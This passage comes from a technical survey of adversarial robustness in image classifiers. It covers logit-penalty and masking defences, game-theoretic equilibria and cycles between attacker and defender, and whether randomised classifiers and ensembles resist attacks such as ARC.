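With the penalty, ℓ2 accuracy fell by 8 points during fine-tuning instead of 24. Dai and colleagues later added ℓ∞ attacks and colour changes, using a fine-tuning method that also revisits earlier attacks. The share of images classified correctly under all four attacks was 34.9% with the penalty and 29.4% without. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks raised this share to 37.4% but took 61 hours instead of 27.

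The ℓ2 results are better supported because Dai and colleagues tested them with AutoAttack. They ran StAdv, an attack not seen in training, for only 20 steps, so the rise in accuracy against it from 2.1% to 48.2% needs a stronger test. The gain also depends on the strength of the penalty. In a separate comparison with λ = 0.5 instead of 1, accuracy against StAdv rose from 0.8% to only 17.4%. The penalty roughly doubled the initial training time, from 8.7 to 17.2 hours.

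### Logit regularisation without adversarial training

All of these methods train on attacked images, or at least search for damaging perturbations. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* returns to the hope behind logit squeezing, that a logit penalty can make a network robust without adversarial training. Its penalty is the variance of the logits,

(1/K) · Σ (z_k − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average logit. This amounts to squeezing after subtracting the average. The method also masks parts of the training images that the network misclassifies or is unsure about. It picks the pixels where the product of pixel value and gradient is largest and blends in random Gaussian values. The recipe therefore resembles the combination of squeezing and Gaussian noise that Mosbach and colleagues broke, although here the gradient determines where the noise goes. A further term encourages consistent outputs between the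 masked image and a blank one of the same average brightness.

The main tests used 20-step PGD and AutoAttack's two versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the DLR loss. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, in per cent:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 74.6 | 44.1 | 43.9 | 42.3 |
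| Masking | 85.3 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 1.3 |
| Masking and logit penalty | 87.6 | 62.7 | 36.9 | 43.3 |

Masking alone does well against the cross-entropy attack but fails against the DLR attack. This can happen when large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Adding the logit penalty cut accuracy under the cross-entropy attack from 77.0% to 36.9%, perhaps because smaller logits gave that attack a usable gradient again.

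The combined method's 43.3% under DLR is slightly above the TRADES figure, but the other columns make that advantage doubtful. Its accuracy is 62.7% under PGD and 36.9% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, although both attacks maximise the same loss within the same budget. For TRADES the gap is 0.2 points. The attacks differ in how they choose their steps, so the combined method's large gap probably means that its loss surface traps weaker attacks.

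The table scores each attack separately, so the share of images classified correctly under both versions of Auto-PGD could be anywhere from zero to 36.9%. The TRADES network is also a weak baseline, since Liu and colleagues trained one of the same design to 82.4% clean accuracy and 48.0% under the full AutoAttack. On a small vision transformer, the combined method's accuracy fell to 14.6% and 15.9% under the two Auto-PGD attacks, less than half the TRADES figures.

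These tests are less thorough than those that defeated logit squeezing. Auto-PGD takes large steps, but the main results do not include thousands of random restarts, Square Attack, or an attack designed for this defence. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* states that it does not claim a full AutoAttack evaluation, and it presents its results as tests of a theory about input gradients, not as a finished defence.

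## Equilibria and cycles when classifier and attacker take turns

Adversarial training and successors such as TRADES measure a classifier's performance against an attacker who moves second. In the training loop, however, the classifier and attacker take turns, and this may not lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing its strategy alone. Some versions of the game have no pure equilibrium, and in others one exists but taking turns doesn't lead to it.

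### The advantage of moving second

Let φ(θ, A) be the average loss when the defender uses parameters θ and the attacker uses A, a rule that picks a permitted perturbation for every labelled input. For any particular choices θ′ and A′,

min over θ of φ(θ, A′) ≤ φ(θ′, A′) ≤ max over A of φ(θ′, A)

The left-hand side is the loss that an attacker can guarantee by committing to A′. The right-hand side is the most that a defender who commits to θ′ can lose. Since this holds for every pair of choices, it also holds for each player's best commitment:

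max over A of min over θ of φ(θ, A) ≤ min over θ of max over A of φ(θ, A)

The attacker moves first on the left-hand side, and the classifier moves first on the right. The right-hand side is the objective of adversarial training, with the classifier as Stackelberg leader. The classifier's loss is therefore at least as high as it would be if the attacker had to commit first.

Solving the right-hand side does not always give a Nash equilibrium. In the earlier game with two classifiers and two attacks, classifier B was the right choice for a defender who had to commit. But B and attack 2 are not an equilibrium, because the defender would do better against attack 2 with classifier A.

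A pure equilibrium exists exactly when the two sides of the inequality are equal and each player has a best commitment. A classifier that solves the min-max problem is then part of an equilibrium, but only when paired with a suitable attack. Against another attack that does just as much damage to that classifier, the defender may be able to do better by switching to a different one.

### From spam filters to Stackelberg games

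In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which each side has its own gains and losses. In their main experiments, the spammer gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost one unit for each word added, so adding more than 20 words was never worthwhile. The filter's owner lost at least ten times as much from blocking a legitimate message as from letting spam through.

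They computed one best response for each player. The spammer found the lowest-cost change that would get each message past an ordinary filter. The new filter then allowed for the chance that an innocent-looking message was spam in disguise. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it, while the new filter missed 93. But the new filter's designers knew exactly how the spammer had responded to the old filter, and the spammer could not respond to the new one. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, point out this limitation and instead analyse the equilibria of a game in which the defender has to randomise.

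Dalvi and colleagues proved that a Nash equilibrium exists in one special case, where the attacker can make each possible change for one unit or can't make it at all. They left the general question open and doubted that anyone could compute an equilibrium in practice, because there are so many possible filters. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 possible messages, and so 2^1024 possible filters.

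They also let the players continue for many rounds, and the filter's payoff kept alternating between two values. The spammer added words that were typical of legitimate mail, which made those words common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped counting them as evidence that a message was legitimate. The spammer then dropped them. The next filter, trained on spam without those words, counted them as evidence of legitimacy again, and the spammer went back to using them.

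In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that earlier work unrealistically assumed that the attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a linear classifier to evade it. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) instead modelled both players as moving at once, and found conditions under which the game has a unique equilibrium.

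Brückner and Scheffer (2011) explained in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* that a Nash strategy is safe for the learner only if the attacker plays one too, the equilibrium is unique, and the attacker knows nothing about the model when choosing an attack. A spammer who can probe the filter violates the last condition. Brückner and Scheffer therefore made the learner the leader and let the attacker respond to the finished model. The players' goals need not be directly opposed, but if one's loss is the other's gain, the game becomes a min-max problem like that of adversarial training.

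They trained filters on samples of old email and tested them on later email. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in five. Against the filter from the simultaneous game, it won 16 comparisons and lost 14, so changing the order of moves made little difference. The experiment is a weak test of this, though, because the senders of the later email had never seen these filters and so couldn't respond to them.

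### When a best classifier exists

Deep networks raise the question of whether the leader's problem has a solution at all. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, prove that it does under these assumptions:

- The network has a fixed structure, such as a given depth and width, and its output varies continuously with its parameters and input.
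- Every parameter lies between −E and E for some finite E.
- The loss is a continuous function of the logits.
- The attacker may choose any perturbation within the budget for each input.

By the theorem, a Stackelberg equilibrium then exists, and its parameters solve the adversarial training problem. The second claim follows almost directly from the definitions, since the leader's problem is the min-max problem. The first adds more, because an equilibrium might not exist if the parameters were unlimited. Without the limit, a network that classified every attacked input correctly could always reduce its cross-entropy further by scaling up its logits, so no network would be optimal. The theorem doesn't show that PGD training will find the solution.

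Gao and colleagues also claim that training with the margin loss, the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, gives the highest possible accuracy under attack for a network of that structure. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it assumes that a network that minimises the average margin loss also minimises the number of errors. Suppose one network has worst-case margin losses of −10, −10 and 1 on three inputs, and another has −1 on all three. The first has the lower average, −6.3 against −1, but an attacker can fool it on the third input and can't fool the second network on any of them.

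For a finite training set, they compare the loss under three orders of play. It is highest (or tied for highest) when the classifier moves first, lowest when the attacker moves first, and in between when both move at once and may randomise.

### A cycle with one feature

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study what happens when each player in turn makes a full best response. The attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current classifier, and the defender then trains to completion on the attacked data. Their classifier is linear, with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights:

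average of max(0, 1 − y · w·(x + δ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

A single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose its value is 0.2 for every input with label +1 and −0.2 for every input with label −1, and ε = 0.5. The attacker can change the value for the positive class to any m from −0.3 to 0.7, and the value for the negative class becomes −m. If λ = 1, the loss is 1 − wm + w²/2 for the weights that occur here, so the defender's best weight is w = m.

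| Player who moves | Attacked mean, positive class | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, on clean data | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.980 |
| Attacker | −0.3 | 0.2 | 1.080 |
| Defender | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.955 |
| Attacker | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.255 |
| Defender | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.755 |
| Attacker | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.455 |
| Defender | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.955 |

The last row repeats the third, so the cycle never ends. When the weight is positive, the attacker pushes the mean below zero, and the defender responds by making the weight negative. The attacker then pushes the mean back up, and the defender reverses the weight again. Each player responds optimally to the other's last move, yet after every attack the loss is higher than 1, which a defender could guarantee by ignoring the feature.

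The game has a pure Nash equilibrium in which the attacker lowers the mean by exactly 0.2, to zero, and the defender sets the weight to zero. The feature now carries no information, so the defender can't gain by using it. The attacker can't gain either, because no perturbation affects a classifier that ignores the feature.

Taking turns doesn't reach this equilibrium even if the defender starts with a weight of zero. Every perturbation is then an equally good attack, so the attacker has no reason to pick the one that cancels the mean. Balcan and colleagues' worst-case attack, −yε · sign(w), leaves the feature unchanged when w is zero. The defender therefore trains on data in which the feature has a mean of 0.2, gives it a weight of 0.2, and the cycle starts again.

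### The general result for linear classifiers

Balcan and colleagues extend this to many features. They assume that each feature has opposite means in the two classes and that the features are independent given the label. They call a feature non-robust if the absolute value of its mean is at most ε. If a non-robust feature has a positive weight after one round, its weight after the next is zero or negative. If its weight is negative, the next is zero or positive.

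This alone doesn't rule out convergence, because the weights could shrink to zero. To rule it out, they consider data with one robust feature, which equals the label with probability p, and d non-robust features with positive means μ_j below ε/2. If d and λ are large enough, the non-robust features hold at least this share of the total squared weight after every round:

(1 − ε)² / ( (1 − ε)² + Σ(μ_j + ε)² )

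They also show that the total weight stays above a fixed positive value. The weights on the non-robust features therefore keep changing sign without shrinking to zero, and training never converges.

Four further theorems describe the equilibrium:

- A pure Nash equilibrium always exists in this linear game.
- At any equilibrium, every non-robust feature has a weight of zero.
- All equilibria have the same classifier.
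- A defender who solves the min-max problem directly also gives the non-robust features no weight.

To prove that an equilibrium exists, Balcan and colleagues construct the attack, which shifts each robust feature by the full budget ε and cancels the mean of each non-robust one. For example, at ε = 0.5 a robust feature with a mean of 0.8 still has a mean of 0.3 after the attack, so the classifier can use it.

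Whether a feature counts as "robust" here depends only on its mean, which can be misleading. Suppose a feature equals 10 times the label for 4% of inputs and zero for the rest. Its mean is 0.4, so it counts as non-robust at ε = 0.5, although an attacker can't hide a value of 10 with a change of 0.5. The equilibrium classifier ignores this feature, but a non-linear classifier could use the large values safely.

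The experiments compare training by turns with optimal adversarial training, which here means solving the min-max problem directly. This is easy for a linear classifier because a formula gives the worst perturbation. The artificial dataset had a robust feature that was right 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features with a mean and standard deviation of 0.01. The perturbation budget was 0.02. Training by turns gave 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack, while the direct method gave 70% on both.

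These results make sense because averaging 2,000 such features cancels most of the noise and predicts the label almost perfectly, but the attacker can reverse the average's sign by shifting each feature by twice its mean.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, with an attack budget of 64 on the 0–255 pixel scale. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80% with the direct method and 20% with training by turns. The weights changed almost three times as much per round with training by turns. At a budget of 96, accuracy was about 50% with the direct method and zero with training by turns. At 128, it was zero with both.

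### Attackers who pay for needless changes

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* proves that a pure equilibrium exists, while *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that none does. The results are compatible because they concern different attackers.

Pinot and colleagues let the defender classify inputs by the sign of any continuous function, and the payoff is the error rate. They first consider an attacker who faces no penalty for changing inputs. Suppose there is one feature, the two classes follow bell curves centred at 1 and −1, and the attacker can move each input by at most 0.5. The attacker shifts each whole class by 0.5 towards the other, so the centres move to 0.5 and −0.5. The best boundary is still at zero, so neither player has a reason to change. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial because the attacker moves even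 inputs that were already misclassified or are too far from the boundary for the attack to change their classification.

They then penalize the attacker for either the share of inputs changed or the average distance moved. They prove that under either penalty, however small, the game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

An example with a penalty for each changed input shows why. Suppose that 90 positive and 10 negative inputs lie within reach of the boundary on its positive side, with the numbers reversed on the other side. The attacker moves the 90 correctly classified inputs on each side across the boundary and leaves the others alone, since the classifier already gets those wrong. The positive side of this zone now holds 100 negative inputs and the negative side holds 100 positive ones. The defender's best response is to swap the labels in the zone, which corrects all 200 errors. The original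 classifier was therefore not a best response to the attack, and the theorem shows that the same is true of every classifier in their game.

In the linear game's equilibrium, the attacker cancels features that the classifier does not use, so the attack does no damage. Pinot and colleagues' attacker would never make this attack, because any penalty for changing those features would make it better to leave them alone. The defender would then start using them again.

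A penalty for moving the data doesn't always remove the equilibrium. In the one-feature example, suppose the attacker's penalty is 0.1 for each unit by which the mean moves. At a weight of 0.1, lowering the mean increases the loss by exactly as much as the penalty, so the attacker has no reason to move away from a mean of 0.1. The defender's best weight for that mean is also 0.1, so an equilibrium still exists, but at a different point. Pinot and colleagues' attacker also gains only when a prediction changes, whereas an attacker facing the hinge loss can gain from a small shift that leaves the prediction the same. Their defender can also relabel a narrow zone, which a linear classifier can't do.

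Pinot and colleagues draw two broader conclusions that need qualification. The first is that moving first must put a player at a strict disadvantage, because the game has no pure equilibrium. The lack of an equilibrium isn't enough to show this, since a game with infinitely many possible moves may have no best move. For example, suppose the defender picks any number above zero and loses that amount, whatever the attacker does. No equilibrium exists, because a smaller number is always better, but the defender can get its loss as close to zero as it likes whether it moves first or second.

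They also conclude that adversarial training will never achieve a perfect defence, because a new optimal attack always exists after training. This is consistent with the theorem of Gao and colleagues that a best network exists, because "best" there means the lowest loss against an attacker who moves second. Such a network need not be the best choice against every individual attack, as classifier B in the earlier game shows. The lack of a pure equilibrium suggests that randomising might help, but it doesn't make the min-max solution a bad choice, because a defender facing white-box attackers has to commit first anyway.

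### Small steps instead of full best responses

Balcan and colleagues note that their analysis assumes both players find exact best responses, which may not hold in practice. PGD training differs from the procedure they analyse because it usually makes only one small parameter update per attack.

The one-feature example shows how much the size of the update matters. With a positive weight, the attacked mean is −0.3 and the gradient of the loss is w + 0.3. With a negative weight, the mean is 0.7 and the gradient is w − 0.7. If the defender takes a gradient step of size η between 0 and 1, the new weight is

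(1 − η)w − 0.3η if w is positive

(1 − η)w + 0.7η if w is negative

With a step size η of 1, the defender plays the full best response and the weight cycles between −0.3 and 0.7. With smaller steps, the weight eventually stays between −0.3η and 0.7η, which is between −0.03 and 0.07 at η = 0.1. If the defender reduces η to zero slowly enough, the weight converges to its equilibrium value of zero.

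The MNIST experiments support this. The results above used five parameter updates for each attack. With one update, training by turns was about as robust as the direct method. With two, its accuracy under attack fell by about 10 points, and with three by almost 20. The result for one update follows from Danskin's theorem, because the two methods then take the same step, though Balcan and colleagues call it surprising.

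The linear result is therefore weak evidence that PGD training cycles. Small enough steps prevent cycling for a linear classifier, whose worst-case loss is convex, but deep networks have no such guarantee. Balcan and colleagues didn't test any deep networks, so their experiments don't show whether training one would cycle.

The result applies more directly to a defender who retrains in long rounds. For example, the defender might collect the attacks that got past a spam filter, train a new filter on them until training converges, and then release it. Dalvi and colleagues saw the same words go in and out of use in a similar repeated game. The defender could avoid the cycle by computing new attacks throughout training instead of training each new filter only on the last round's attacks.

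## Whether randomised classifiers do better

When no single classifier is best against every attack, the defender could pick one of several at random for each input. In the earlier game with two classifiers and two attacks, this raised the defender's guaranteed accuracy from 50% to 60%, because the attacker couldn't see which classifier had been picked. The benefit is harder to judge for real classifiers, because the defender could also train a different single classifier, and because attacks built for one network can fail against a random choice between several.

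### Two classifiers on a line

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which choosing between classifiers at random helps. Half of all inputs belong to the negative class and lie at 0. The other half belong to the positive class and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The left classifier labels inputs positive only below −0.5, and the right classifier only above 0.5.

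Each classifier misclassifies a quarter of clean inputs and, under attack, every input. Against the left classifier, for example, the attacker moves the inputs at 0 to −1 and those at −1 to 0. The attacker doesn't need to move the inputs at 1, because the left classifier already gets them wrong.

Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin between the two. The attacker can still fool both classifiers on every positive input by moving it to 0. But a negative input moved to −1 fools only the left classifier, and one moved to 1 fools only the right. The error under attack is therefore

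½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

The attacker also has a reason to randomise. If it always moved negative inputs to 1, a defender who knew this could always use the left classifier and cut the error to a half. If the attacker tosses a fair coin too, the error is three quarters whichever classifier the defender uses, so the two coin tosses form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

However, a classifier that always answers "positive" would be wrong only half the time. No defence can do better, because the attacker can move every input to 0, where the two classes are identical. The example shows that mixing these two classifiers beats using either alone, but it does not show that a defender who can choose any classifier needs to randomise.

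### When both sides may randomise

Meunier and colleagues represent an attack as a shifted data distribution. The attacker starts with the original distribution of labelled inputs and moves each part of it by at most ε, without changing any labels. The attacker may also split a part, for instance by moving half of the inputs at 0 left and half right. Splitting helps only an attacker who has to commit before the classifier is chosen. An attacker who already knows the classifier or mixture gains nothing from splitting, because they can move each input to the point within reach that is worst for the classifier or mixture.

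Let μ be the defender's probabilities for the available classifiers and Q the attacker's shifted distribution. The main theorem is

min over μ of max over Q of error(μ, Q) = max over Q of min over μ of error(μ, Q)

The defender commits first on the left-hand side, and the attacker commits first on the right. The order of moves therefore doesn't affect the value of the game when both may randomise. Such a result is possible because the expected error is linear in each player's probabilities, as in a finite game.

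The theorem assumes that the loss lies between zero and a fixed maximum. It also assumes that wherever the loss jumps as the input changes, the loss takes the higher value at the jump. Error counts meet both conditions if the network's output varies continuously and a tie counts as an error. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so it doesn't meet the first condition unless the defender caps it.

The theorem guarantees approximate equilibria, in which the defender's mixture of classifiers comes arbitrarily close to the best possible error. It does not guarantee an exact equilibrium because a best mixture may not exist, although a worst shifted distribution always does. If the defender has a finite list of classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists. Neither result measures how much the defender gains by randomising.

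### A floor on every classifier's error

The right-hand side of the theorem, where the attacker commits first, also gives a lower bound on the error of any classifier under attack. The attacker raises this bound by making the classes overlap as much as possible.

An attacker who can move each input by up to ε can make two inputs identical if they are at most 2ε apart, by moving both to the midpoint. Suppose a dataset has ten positive and ten negative inputs, and the attacker can do this to six separate pairs, each with one positive and one negative input. Any classifier gets at most one input in each pair right, so it makes at least six errors on the 20 inputs, or 30%.

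Finding the best pairing is a problem in optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Here a move of up to 2ε is free and a longer one costs 1. Four of the ten positive inputs have no partner, so the transport cost is 0.4. If the two classes are equally common,

floor = (1 − transport cost) / 2

which again gives 30%. On the line every input has a partner, so the cost is zero and the floor is a half, exactly the error of the constant classifier. If no two inputs of different classes are within 2ε, the floor is zero, but that doesn't mean anyone can train a network to reach it.

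*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute the floor for any finite dataset and any number of classes. The method lists every group of inputs from different classes that the attacker could move to the same place. Within each group, the probabilities of a correct answer can add up to at most 1. The best randomised classifier maximises the average probability within these limits. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently once the list is complete. For a single classifier, every probability has to be 0 or 1, and the problem becomes set packing, which is much harder.

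A floor computed from a sample is on average too low for the population, because the best classifier for the sample can fit its peculiarities. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove that, under certain conditions, the computed floor is approximately normally distributed around its own average when the sample is large. This result doesn't measure how far that average lies below the true floor, so they prove a second result, for smoothed data, that is centred on the population value. Both results require a certain solution of the transport problem to be unique. They prove that it is unique for two classes whose inputs have smooth enough distributions over connected regions.

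### With two classes, one classifier is enough

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that for any randomised classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. Let h(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "positive". For each threshold α between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that answers "positive" when h(x) is above α. The theorem is

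error of the randomised classifier ≥ average error of the threshold classifiers

where all errors are under attack. At least one threshold classifier does as well as the average or better, so it also matches or beats the randomised one.

The proof works because the same perturbation of an input is the most damaging one for every threshold classifier. To attack a negative input, the attacker moves it to the point within reach where h is highest, whatever the threshold. This single perturbation fools every threshold classifier that the attacker could fool separately, so choosing among them at random gives no protection.

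In the example on the line, h equals ½ outside the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 and 0 inside it. A threshold below ½ gives a classifier that is right on every clean input and wrong on every attacked one, so its error under attack is 1. A higher threshold gives a classifier that always answers "negative" and is wrong half the time. The coin toss has the average of these two errors, ¾, so the constant classifier does better than both the coin toss and the other threshold classifier.

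The defender may not be able to use the threshold classifier. When the defender chooses at random among several classifiers, the threshold classifier is a weighted vote among them, and a vote among linear classifiers is usually not linear. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe a set of four points on which every linear classifier has an error of at least a third, while a fair coin toss between two linear classifiers has an error of a quarter. Voting also requires running every classifier on each input, instead of just one.

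Pinot and colleagues had proved an apparently opposite result, that a mixture can outperform any single classifier even with two classes. The results differ because their attacker is penalised for changing inputs. When the penalty is a fixed amount per changed input, the mixture uses its second classifier with a probability smaller than the penalty, so the penalty for an attack that fools only that classifier exceeds the expected gain. The result doesn't carry over to the usual threat model, where changing inputs carries no penalty and the attacker has no reason to forgo such attacks.

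A defender can also remove the randomness from an existing defence. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) draw many copies of a randomised classifier once, before deployment, and classify each input by majority vote. With two classes, if the original would be right 80% of the time under every permitted change to an input, a vote among enough copies will almost certainly be right under all of them. The vote will probably be wrong if the original would be right only 40% of the time. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this preserves the extent of the original's robustness, and in their experiments it improved a defence based on random filters.

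### Three or more classes

With more classes, randomising can help even a defender who can use any classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2025) place five equally common points, each of a different class, in a ring. The attacker can move any two neighbours to the same place, but no other pair.

A deterministic classifier can protect only one of any two neighbours, so it protects at most two of the five points and has an error of 3/5. A randomised classifier can flip a fair coin to choose between the two possible classes wherever neighbours meet. It then classifies every point correctly at least half the time, and the error is 1/2.

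Two classes can't produce this ring. Neighbours must have different labels, so the labels would have to alternate, which is impossible with an odd number of points.

The benefit can be much larger. Suppose n points of different classes are all exactly 2ε apart under ℓ2, so that the attacker can move any two to the same place, but never three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one point, while a randomised one can again be right half the time on all of them. With ten points, their error rates under attack are 90% and 50%. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the difference between the two error rates can come arbitrarily close to a half.

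They also prove that randomising can't help unless the data contain at least one of three structures. The first is a ring of more than three points, and the second is the same pattern with linked and unlinked pairs swapped. The third is a group in which every two points can meet but the whole group can't. Having such a structure doesn't guarantee a benefit. If images of different classes are all more than 2ε apart, none of these structures exists, and any benefit from randomising must come from the limits of the networks the defender can train.

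### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a defence called boosted adversarial training. The defender trains one network with PGD, attacks it, and trains a second network in the ordinary way on the resulting adversarial examples. For each input, the defender uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. An attack on the first network should fail against the second, which has learned to classify such attacks correctly.

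They tested the mixture on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 with 100 steps of PGD, five times as many as in training. They adapted the attack to the mixture by maximising the average loss of the two networks, weighted by each network's probability in the mixture. Accuracy under attack was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network, while clean accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.83. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 0.26 to 0.40.

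Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the attack was flawed. For linear classifiers, they proved that each PGD step on the average loss is equivalent to a step against an auxiliary classifier, whose weights combine those of the ensemble's members. This auxiliary classifier need not be in the ensemble, and a perturbation aimed at it may fool none of the members.

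Suppose the true label is positive, the defender chooses between two classifiers by flipping a fair coin, and a perturbation (δ_1, δ_2) gives them scores of 1 + δ_1 and 1 + δ_2. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1.2.

| Perturbation | Scores | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.85, −0.85) | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.62 | 100% |
| (−1.2, 0) | −0.2, 1 | 0.56 | 50% |

PGD selects the first perturbation because it produces a higher average loss, although it fools neither classifier. More computation doesn't solve this. When Dbouk and Shanbhag gave PGD a random start and ten restarts, one ensemble's measured accuracy rose from 61.1% to 63.0%. Two members' gradients can also cancel out, leaving the attack with no direction to follow.

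### Attacking the members one at a time

Their replacement attack is called ARC, for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers". For linear members it works as follows:

1. Start with the member that the defender uses most often.
2. Find the shortest route to that member's decision boundary.
3. If the boundary is within the budget, add enough movement in that direction to fool the member, and rescale the perturbation to fit the budget.
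4. Keep the change unless it raises the ensemble's expected accuracy, then go on to the next member.

For neural networks, ARC treats each member as linear near the current point and repeats the procedure in small steps. In the linear two-class case, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if every member classifies an input correctly and some permitted change would fool at least one, ARC will find such a change, though not necessarily the most damaging one.

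They rebuilt the boosted ensembles and attacked them with both methods. The table gives accuracy in per cent under ℓ∞ attacks, with a perturbation budget of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | One trained network, PGD | Ensemble, average-loss PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |
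| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

Under ARC, every ensemble did worse than the single adversarially trained network it contained. This comparison used different attacks for the two defences, but Dbouk and Shanbhag also ran ARC throughout while varying the probability of choosing each network. Accuracy was always highest when the defender used only the adversarially trained network.

The original figure of 0.55 was in fact too high to be possible. The second network has no robustness of its own, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) point out in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. Suppose the first network resists attacks on 42% of images. On those, the attacker can still fool the second network, which leaves the ensemble right 80% of the time. On the other 58%, the attacker can fool the first network, which leaves it right at most 20% of the time.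 Accuracy therefore can't exceed

0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.452

Training members to have different weaknesses isn't enough either. In the 2022 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained with an earlier method. Each was about 87% accurate on attacks computed against the others, but had no accuracy on attacks computed against itself. If no perturbation could fool two of them at once, a random choice would be right two-thirds of the time. The random choice was 43.4% accurate against average-loss PGD but only 14.9% accurate against ARC, so many images had perturbations that fooled several members at once.

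### Mixing networks of similar strength

The 2023 paper gives an exact rule for when a mixture of two classifiers helps. Let η_1 and η_2 be their errors under attack, and let m be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same perturbation. A fair coin toss has an error of

(η_1 + η_2 − m) / 2

and this beats both classifiers exactly when m is greater than the difference between η_1 and η_2. When it does, no other probabilities do as well. On the line both errors are 1 and m is a half, which gives three quarters again. Boosted adversarial training pairs a fairly robust network with one that the attacker can always fool, so the difference between their errors is large and a mixture is unlikely to help.

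For a larger ensemble, the error of any mixture is at least the smallest value of η_k/k, where η_k is the k-th lowest error among the individual classifiers. Four networks with errors of 50% could therefore reach 12.5% if their weaknesses never overlapped, but in practice attacks on one network often work on others too.

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a training method called BARRE. The first network gets ordinary PGD training. Each later network starts from the previous one's parameters and trains on attacks against the whole ensemble, including itself, so that it isn't easy to attack. They compared BARRE with independently trained networks and with MRBoost, a method that averages the members' outputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under the ARC attack.

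| Defence | Networks run per input | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 1 | 81.0 | 48.7 |
| Random choice of four, trained independently | 1 | 81.0 | 51.4 |
| Random choice of four, BARRE | 1 | 83.5 | 52.1 |
| Average of four, MRBoost | 4 | 85.1 | 52.2 |

Choosing randomly among networks of similar robustness gained about three points, most of which came without any special training method. Averaging was just as robust and had higher clean accuracy, so the main advantage of randomising is that it runs one network per input instead of four, though the defender still has to train and store all four. Meunier and colleagues' own training method also gained little, just over one point on CIFAR-10, and training two networks took about four times as long as training one. They tested with versions of Auto-PGD adapted to mixtures, before ARC existed.

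All these accuracies assume that the attacker gets one attempt per input. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) note that other researchers have studied attackers who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. If a randomised classifier is right 75% of the time on an attacked image and makes a fresh draw for each submission, an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 94% chance of causing at least one error. A deterministic classifier that gets the image right once will do so all ten times.

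## Games in which attacker and defender want different things

When an attacker and a defender compete over a classifier's error rate, the game is zero-sum, but training uses cross-entropy in place of the error rate. Cevher, Robey and three co-authors argue that this substitute works for the defender but misleads the attacker, so the two players should optimise different functions. In other settings the players' aims themselves differ, as with a fraudster and the owner of an email filter.

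### Why cross-entropy misleads an attacker

A wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so the error rate is at most the average loss divided by ln 2. A low average loss therefore guarantees the defender few errors, but an attacker who raises the loss may cause no errors at all, because the loss can rise while every answer stays correct.

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can therefore pass over an adversarial example in favour of an input that the network classifies correctly, as in the earlier ten-class case. A correct answer with a probability of 0.11 has a loss of 2.21, while a wrong answer that gives the true class 0.49 and a rival 0.51 has a loss of 0.71. With K classes, the loss can be almost ln K for a correct answer and barely above ln 2 for a wrong one. A loss between 0.69 and 2.30 therefore doesn't show whether a ten-class network is right, and with 1,000 classes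 the ambiguous range extends to 6.91.

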